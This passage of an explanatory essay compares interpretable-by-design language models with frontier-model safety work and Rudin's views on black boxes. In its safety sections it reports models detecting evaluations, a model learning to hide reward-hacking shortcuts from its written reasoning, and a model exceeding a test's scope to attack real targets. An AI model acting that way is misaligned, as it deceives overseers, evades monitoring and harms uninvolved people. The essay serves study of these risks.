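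As in circuit tracing, the residual guarantees that the parts add up to the exact score, so the match is not evidence that the concepts matter. Training gives the concepts a real role by randomly removing the residual, so that the model cannot rely on it too much, and by often replacing the model's concept predictions with the correct labels early on. Before the model was trained to follow instructions, concepts accounted for about 88% of the total size of the contributions. That figure includes unnamed concepts, so it does not mean that people can read 88% of a prediction. The team kept the residual because the model's performance dropped too much when they removed it altogether.

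Steerling also does not separate its concepts in the way that concept whitening is meant to. It has far more concepts than its internal state has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap.

The concepts were also unreliable as controls, even though they were part of the model's computation. When the researchers tried to steer the model by adding a concept's direction to its internal state, roughly a third of the concepts never became active at any strength. Steering improved after further training that included examples of it, scoring 1.148 on a 0–2 scale that combines the presence of the concept with the quality of the text. Asking for the concept in the prompt had scored 1.156 on the earlier version of the model.

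Steerling also uses Integrated Gradients to score how much each input token mattered. The team replaces the method's usual arbitrary reference input with a "mask" token that the model learned to treat as missing information. This is a sensible improvement, but the method is still complete and linear, and a proof shows that scores from methods with these two properties can be no better than guessing.

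### What the concept layer costs

To measure how much the concept layer hurts performance, Madsen and colleagues trained two kinds of language model with and without it. One kind predicts the next token, and the other, called a diffusion model, fills in masked tokens. For each version, they trained models of several sizes at four levels of compute spanning about three orders of magnitude. They conclude that the layer reduces performance by a small amount that stays fixed as models scale up.

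The results support the claim that the concept layer's performance penalty does not grow with scale, but they leave the size of the penalty uncertain. For next-token models, ten times as much computing power reduced the best achievable loss by about 13% without the concept layer and about 15% with it. Madsen and colleagues attribute this difference to the library having the same number of concepts at every scale. The concept layer therefore takes up about 89% of the parameters in a model with 10 million parameters but only 4% in Steerling-8B. As a result, the smallest models do unusually badly, which makes later progress look faster. The difference may not mean that the interpretable models would eventually overtake the others.

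The team compared the full-size Steerling with other developers' models, not with an otherwise identical model that lacked the concept layer. Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size averaged between 48.2% and 67.3%, with an overall mean of 57.8%. Those models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power and had different training data, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the drop in performance caused by interpretability. The gap was wider after the models were trained to follow instructions, with Steerling averaging 33.6% on six benchmarks and five other models averaging 45.4%.

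### Prototypes for text

PRISM, which Ley and colleagues presented in July 2026, adapts the prototype network to text. Each prototype represents a group of similar contexts from the training data. Unlike ProtoPNet, PRISM does not move its prototypes onto individual training examples, because one context can have many reasonable next words. At each token, the model picks the few prototypes most similar to its internal state and combines them:

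$$\ell_t = W r_t + \sum_{i \in \mathcal{K}_t} a_{t,i}\,(W p_i)$$

At position *t*, *ℓ<sub>t</sub>* is the list of scores for all possible next tokens, and *𝒦<sub>t</sub>* is the set of active prototypes. Each *p<sub>i</sub>* is a prototype, and *a<sub>t,i</sub>* is its similarity to the current context and is never negative. *W* converts internal states into token scores, so *Wp<sub>i</sub>* is a fixed list of the tokens whose scores the prototype raises. The residual *r<sub>t</sub>* is again what is left over.

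One example in the paper is a children's story with the line "it can be fixed with a little ...". One active prototype favours common phrases, such as "a little bit", and another favours practical words, such as "help". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the phrase prototype has a similarity of 0.8 and scores "help" at 1 and "bit" at 5, while the practical prototype has a similarity of 0.5 and scores "help" at 6 and "bit" at 0.

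| Contribution | "help" | "bit" |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase prototype | 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 |
| Practical prototype | 0.5 × 6 = 3.0 | 0.5 × 0 = 0.0 |
| Residual | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| Total | 4.4 | 3.9 |

The prototypes alone favour "bit" by 0.2, but the residual changes the answer to "help". A reader can see that the residual changed the answer, but not why. In a real PRISM model trained on children's stories, removing the residual raised the loss from 1.25 to 1.89, which nearly doubles the perplexity. Removing the prototypes instead raised the loss by about 8, so the model relies much more on the prototypes than on the residual. Using 64 prototypes per token instead of 16 made the residual matter less but made each explanation four times as long.

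Ley and colleagues trained versions of PRISM with 124 million to 1.6 billion parameters and compared them with ordinary models trained on the same text. At 10 billion tokens, PRISM's average accuracy on seven benchmarks ranged from 2.4 percentage points below the ordinary model's to slightly above it. The largest gap was on a collection called Nemotron, where the 1.6-billion-parameter PRISM scored 47.3% and the ordinary model 49.7%. PRISM caught up after training on 50 billion tokens, five times as many.

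The children's-story experiments also give the best evidence that the Rashomon effect extends to language. Adding the training terms that tie prototypes to real contexts raised the loss only from 1.244 to 1.251, while a measure of how closely prototypes match real contexts rose from 0.18 to 0.99. When the researchers attached prototypes to a finished network instead, the measure reached only 0.47 at a similar loss. This supports Rudin's advice to build in interpretability from the start, at least for small models and simple text.

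PRISM also makes it faster to trace an output to training data. On a model with 124 million parameters, it scored training passages 470 times as fast as EK-FAC, an established method for estimating how much each training example influenced an output. Most of the speedup came from storing a short record of the prototypes active at each training position. Without these records, PRISM was only about twice as fast. Its rankings overlapped substantially with those from EK-FAC. A stricter test would remove the top-ranked passages, retrain the model and check whether the output changed. Ley and colleagues leave such studies to future work.

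### The unread part of the network

Steerling and PRISM both make the last step, from concepts or prototypes to the next token, readable. The transformer before it, a large network that turns the text so far into an internal state, is as opaque as before. If Steerling completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, its concept layer might show that a concept for Texas had made "Austin" more likely. It would not show how the network got from Dallas to Texas, which is the kind of step researchers try to find with circuit tracing.

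Madsen and colleagues say they do not claim that people can understand the entire model. Rudin's survey distinguishes fully interpretable models from partially interpretable ones, and both systems are only partially interpretable. So is ProtoPNet, but a person can at least look at a photograph and check whether the network has found a bird's head. Checking up to 160 concepts at every token of a long answer is much harder, and most of those concepts have no name from the library. PRISM's prototypes do have names, but another language model wrote the names after training, so they are post-hoc explanations.

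Ley and colleagues suggest placing prototypes inside the transformer as well, so that researchers could trace which early prototypes activated later ones. They compare the result to the circuits studied in mechanistic interpretability.

### Mechanistic researchers change the training too

Some mechanistic researchers have moved in the same direction. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small language models in which almost all the weights are zero, which removes most of the possible connections between units. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can draw on only a few others, which makes the network less likely to spread one concept across many neurons. The OpenAI team limited the connections throughout the network and then examined what it had learned. Unlike Guide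 Labs, they did not supply any concepts.

They tested the models on simple Python coding tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the network as they could while keeping performance at a fixed level. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss. In the quotation-mark circuit, one neuron detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention step finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end.

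One circuit tracks nested brackets by averaging a signal over the preceding text. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute this signal and cause mistakes, and it did. This is stronger evidence for their explanation than a plausible description of the circuit, because they had not used these mistakes to develop the explanation.

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. Making the weights sparser also reduced performance at a given size, although larger models improved the balance between performance and interpretability. The researchers had not managed to keep the circuits simple in models with more than tens of millions of non-zero weights. Steerling and PRISM are far larger because they leave most of the network unmodified, whereas the sparse models make more of the computation readable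 but are much less capable.

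## Frontier models, safety and when an opaque system may be used

No interpretable model yet works as well as a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Steerling-8B and PRISM make only their last step readable, and neither is near the frontier. Rudin's usual advice for bail and lending, to use an interpretable model instead, therefore can't be applied directly to frontier models.

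### What Rudin says about language models

Rudin used to think that interpretability was seldom worth the effort when little was at stake. For example, an advertiser whose ads reach the right people has little reason to ask how. In a 2023 Quanta Magazine interview, *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes*, she said that ChatGPT had changed her mind. She argued that large language and image models are harder to control if nobody can interpret them, so they are likely to help dangerous misinformation spread faster. She added that it would be useful to know why a model produces something offensive.

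Her reason seems to be that a system writing for millions of people can do a lot of damage, even if each conversation is trivial and one misleading paragraph usually does little.

She has no method for such systems. In an August 2026 interview with AIhub, *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, she said that researchers have no idea how to make large language models interpretable because they don't know what interpretability means for these models. In Gulan's *Opening the Black Box*, an undated interview, she compared the way the models store information to a smoothie. Her lab could require a bird classifier to reason by comparison with known birds, but nobody has agreed on a similar requirement for a system that writes software, answers medical questions and tells stories, so the penalty and the constraint in her training problem are still undefined for such a system.

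In the Gulan interview, Rudin also says policymakers should forbid black boxes in high-stakes decisions unless there is a compelling reason to use one, because a model's designers have far more power than the people subject to its decisions. She told AIhub that black boxes are generally fine when errors matter little, as when a website labels pictures of dogs, or when a person can check or correct the output, as when a model outlines organs in a medical scan and a human fixes the lines. She does not discuss mechanistic interpretability or AI systems escaping human control in any of the three interviews.

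### Why good behaviour in tests may not be enough

Rudin and many AI safety researchers reject the view that careful testing makes interpretable models unnecessary. Rudin told Quanta that people used to insist on this view after her talks. The safety researchers reject it because a frontier model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, which a recidivism score like COMPAS cannot do.

Developers train and test models by their behaviour, but a model that shares its developers' aims and one that behaves well only when someone is probably watching can give identical answers in a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers see a 10% chance that a model has harmful aims, and that a harmless model passes their test 99% of the time. If a harmful model would pass half the time, a pass lowers their estimate to about 5%. But if it would detect the test and also pass 99% of the time, a pass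 leaves the estimate at 10%, and repeating the test does not help. Evidence from inside the model might help, since it need not depend on how the model behaves in front of testers.

Recent observations make the worry less hypothetical. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body that tests frontier models before release, defines monitorability in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular system. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make this possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

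In one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and it could behave identically either way. But OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when it told them a monitor was watching, so at least some behaviour changes.

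### Why written reasoning may not be enough either

Frontier models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it much more easily than they can trace circuits. This works less well if a model does not need to write its reasoning down. 凤凰网 reports that, without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about six minutes.

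Training can also make written reasoning less informative. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to score well without doing the task as intended. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

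Google compared this with a similar run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Even at the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the shortcuts, so a monitor reading it would have caught many of them. But a developer who saw only the 61% fall might have wrongly thought the problem was getting better.

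### An incident during a test

An incident in July 2026 is an example of the harm that safety researchers fear. UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5, an earlier Anthropic model, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

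Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, examined an attempted supply-chain attack (an attack through software or services the victims rely on) against targets that had nothing to do with the test. When the researchers recreated the situation in simulations, the model frequently reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated too. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

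Here a model treated real people as part of a test and behaved worse, whereas the usual worry is that a model will behave too well when it recognises a test. Järviniemi and colleagues found this failure by studying behaviour, written reasoning and answers to direct questions, which counts against the idea that only internal methods can find such failures. Those methods leave uncertain whether the invalid justifications had any role in causing the attacks. A reliable account of the model's internal steps could help to settle that.

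### Should researchers try to reverse engineer frontier models?

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the best-known case for urgently expanding work on mechanistic interpretability. He worried that very powerful systems might arrive before anyone understood how they worked. He was optimistic that researchers could have something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. That timetable is a good reason to start early, but it also means developers may need other safeguards for the models they build in the meantime.

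Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, replied the following month that the programme was unlikely to succeed. Their main theoretical argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a kilobyte, about a billion times smaller. If an explanation that short captured the model's behaviour, they argue, developers could probably have built a far smaller model. This is close to Rudin's argument that an explanation simpler than the model must sometimes be wrong.

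They add that compression loses rare cases first, and that these are often the dangerous ones. This problem has already occurred in circuit tracing, with the disguised request for password-stealing software.

They also cite the field's record. In a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months finding a group of components that seemed to perform one task. Those components worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly, which suggests that other parts of the model were involved. Sparse autoencoders later did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages.

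The compression argument is strong against giving a complete account of a model, but weaker against answering a narrow question about it. For example, whether a model is treating a conversation as a test could have a short answer even if the whole model has no short description. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves favour representation engineering, which looks inside a model for meaningful patterns of activity across many neurons, rather than studying neurons one by one, and tries to strengthen or suppress those patterns. Rudin uses her version of the compression argument to argue for replacing the black box, while Hendrycks and Hiscott accept that capable models will be complex and look for ways to control them.

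Google DeepMind has moved towards narrower aims. In March 2025 it announced that it was giving mechanistic interpretability less priority after disappointing results with sparse autoencoders. Neel Nanda, who leads its mechanistic interpretability team, argued that year that interpretability was unlikely to detect deceptive models reliably but could still be one safeguard among several. In a 2026 research update, DeepMind's language model interpretability team investigated why removing bad examples from training data often fails to remove the bad behaviour. Researchers can make progress on questions like this without fully explaining how the model computes.

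### What internal methods found in Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic's safety assessment of Mythos 5.2 is a good example of what interpretability methods can currently contribute. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit of the model's behaviour. A judge model then scored the evidence that Mythos 5.2 was internally treating the situation as a test. Scores from 2 to 5 meant that the evidence was weak or unconnected to anything Mythos 5.2 did. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice.

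Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The institute's 96% figure instead measured how often the model considered that it might be in a test, whether or not the thought affected its actions.

The result is useful because it concerns choices, which a count of suspicious remarks would not cover. However, cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behaviour. A model that is slightly more polite because it suspects a test is much less worrying than one that hides an attack. Researchers could estimate the effect by suppressing the internal signs of test awareness and rerunning the same audits. They would need to compare the results with those from suppressing random signals, since near-random features have done as well as trained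 ones in some editing tests.

The method itself also has an opaque step, because a judge model turns the internal readings into a score. Anyone relying on the 43% has to trust that model's scoring as well as the interpretability tools.

### Different harms and different audiences

Rudin mostly worries about wrong or unfair decisions about individuals, such as a loan refused because of an error in the applicant's records. The people who need the explanation are the applicant, or a doctor or judge deciding whether to follow the model. They have little time and usually no training in machine learning. An explanation of that one decision may be enough for them if it is short and correct.

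Safety researchers have other users in mind. UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* identifies three tasks in overseeing advanced systems: auditing them before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Specialists do most of this work, so the explanations can be long and technical. But an auditor needs an explanation to support a claim about how the model will behave in untested situations, which is much harder than explaining one past decision. An investigator's task is closer to the cases Rudin discusses, since it concerns something that has already happened.

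The two groups agree more about accountability. Rudin told Gulan that there is no accountability without transparency. Winter (2026) argues similarly in *Suspicious Minds* that AI systems must not become more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise them.

Rudin and frontier developers differ most over what to do when no good explanation of a model exists. Rudin's default in high-stakes decisions is not to use the model. Frontier developers usually use it anyway and rely on a combination of other evidence and safeguards. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the models it covers are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment, meaning harmful aims that affect a model's behaviour generally. The argument draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training methods Anthropic used, and an alignment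 assessment. Anthropic also argues that if such misalignment existed, monitoring and restricted computing environments would probably limit the damage. It lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

### Applying Rudin's rule to frontier models

Rudin does not apply her rule to frontier models in these interviews, so what follows is inferred from what she has said. Frontier models are usually black boxes in both her senses, because they are complex and because they are secret. Her rule would therefore exclude them from bail or credit decisions, where simple models do about as well on tabular data.

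The exception for low-stakes uses would cover someone who asks a chatbot to suggest names for a cat. It less clearly covers a company that offers the same chatbot to hundreds of millions of people, given Rudin's 2023 comments about misinformation.

Her exception for checkable output depends on how hard the output is to check. A doctor can compare an outline of a kidney with the scan in seconds, and a proof checker can verify a formal proof even if nobody knows how the model found it. But a doctor would have to read a whole 500-page medical record to be sure that a summary of it left out nothing important. Agents fit the exception worst, because when a model acts directly on other people's computers, a person who reviews its actions the next day is too late to prevent any harm. Approving each action in advance would solve this but would also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

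That leaves the compelling reason, which Rudin does not define. If it means that no interpretable model can do the task, almost everything frontier models do with language qualifies, and her rule would hardly restrict them. On a stricter reading, the benefit must also justify the risk to people who never agreed to it, such as those targeted in the Mythos 5 incident. This reading better fits her concern about unequal power. An opaque agent with open internet access would then need a much stronger justification than the same model working in a closed environment.

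### Language models that write interpretable models

A language model can also produce an interpretable model and leave the decisions to it. Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026), in *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, present a method called CLIPPER that works this way. It shows a language model up to 100 labelled examples and asks for one rule, written as a short piece of code. The program around the language model tests the rule on all the training data and gives it a weight:

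$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{p+\epsilon}{q+\epsilon}$$

Each training example has an importance, and these add up to 1. *p* is the total importance of the positive examples that the rule covers, *q* is the total for the negative examples it covers, and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If *p* is 0.30 and *q* is 0.10, the rule's weight *α* is about 0.55. The program then lowers the importance of the covered positive examples and raises that of the covered negative ones, so the next sample contains more of the examples that the rules still get wrong. To classify a new case, the program starts with a value that favours "no", adds the weights of the rules that apply, and predicts "yes" if the total is above zero.

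Kumar and colleagues tested CLIPPER on tabular datasets, including COMPAS and a credit dataset. With 1,200 training examples, its average error was 22.5%, compared with 23.4% for an established method for finding rules in the same samples. A version that also received simple statistics about the data had lower error than CORELS at all five training sizes tested. The typical rule set had about 5 to 14 rules and runs without a language model.

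Further experiments suggest that the advantage comes from the language model's background knowledge about what column names such as "age" or "income" mean. That knowledge could include prejudices as well as facts. But a person can read the finished rules and remove any that make no sense, which is the kind of checking Rudin's exception requires.

The same approach can help people oversee frontier models. Kumar and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into a hacking incident that involved OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. METR's researchers worked with AI agents to write simple text patterns that sorted the messages in the case. They did this instead of having language models sort the messages directly because they had found that these models tended to describe other agents' deceptive behaviour too charitably. Such bias is much easier for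 a person to spot in a text pattern than in a language model.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, had coding agents invent new kinds of model for tabular data. The agents repeatedly changed a program, measured its accuracy on 65 datasets and tested whether a language model could predict the program's behaviour from a printed description. One of the new models passed 71% of these readability tests, about the same as ordinary linear regression at 69%, while a leading black-box method passed 17%. The new model's average accuracy ranking was nearly as good as the black box's and far better than linear regression's.

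This supports Rudin's view that people often accept a trade-off because they have not searched hard enough for a model that avoids it. But Singh and colleagues designed the models for AI agents to read, rather than for the people Rudin has in mind. None of their 200 readability tests involved a person, so a model with a high score could still be hard for a doctor or a judge to follow.
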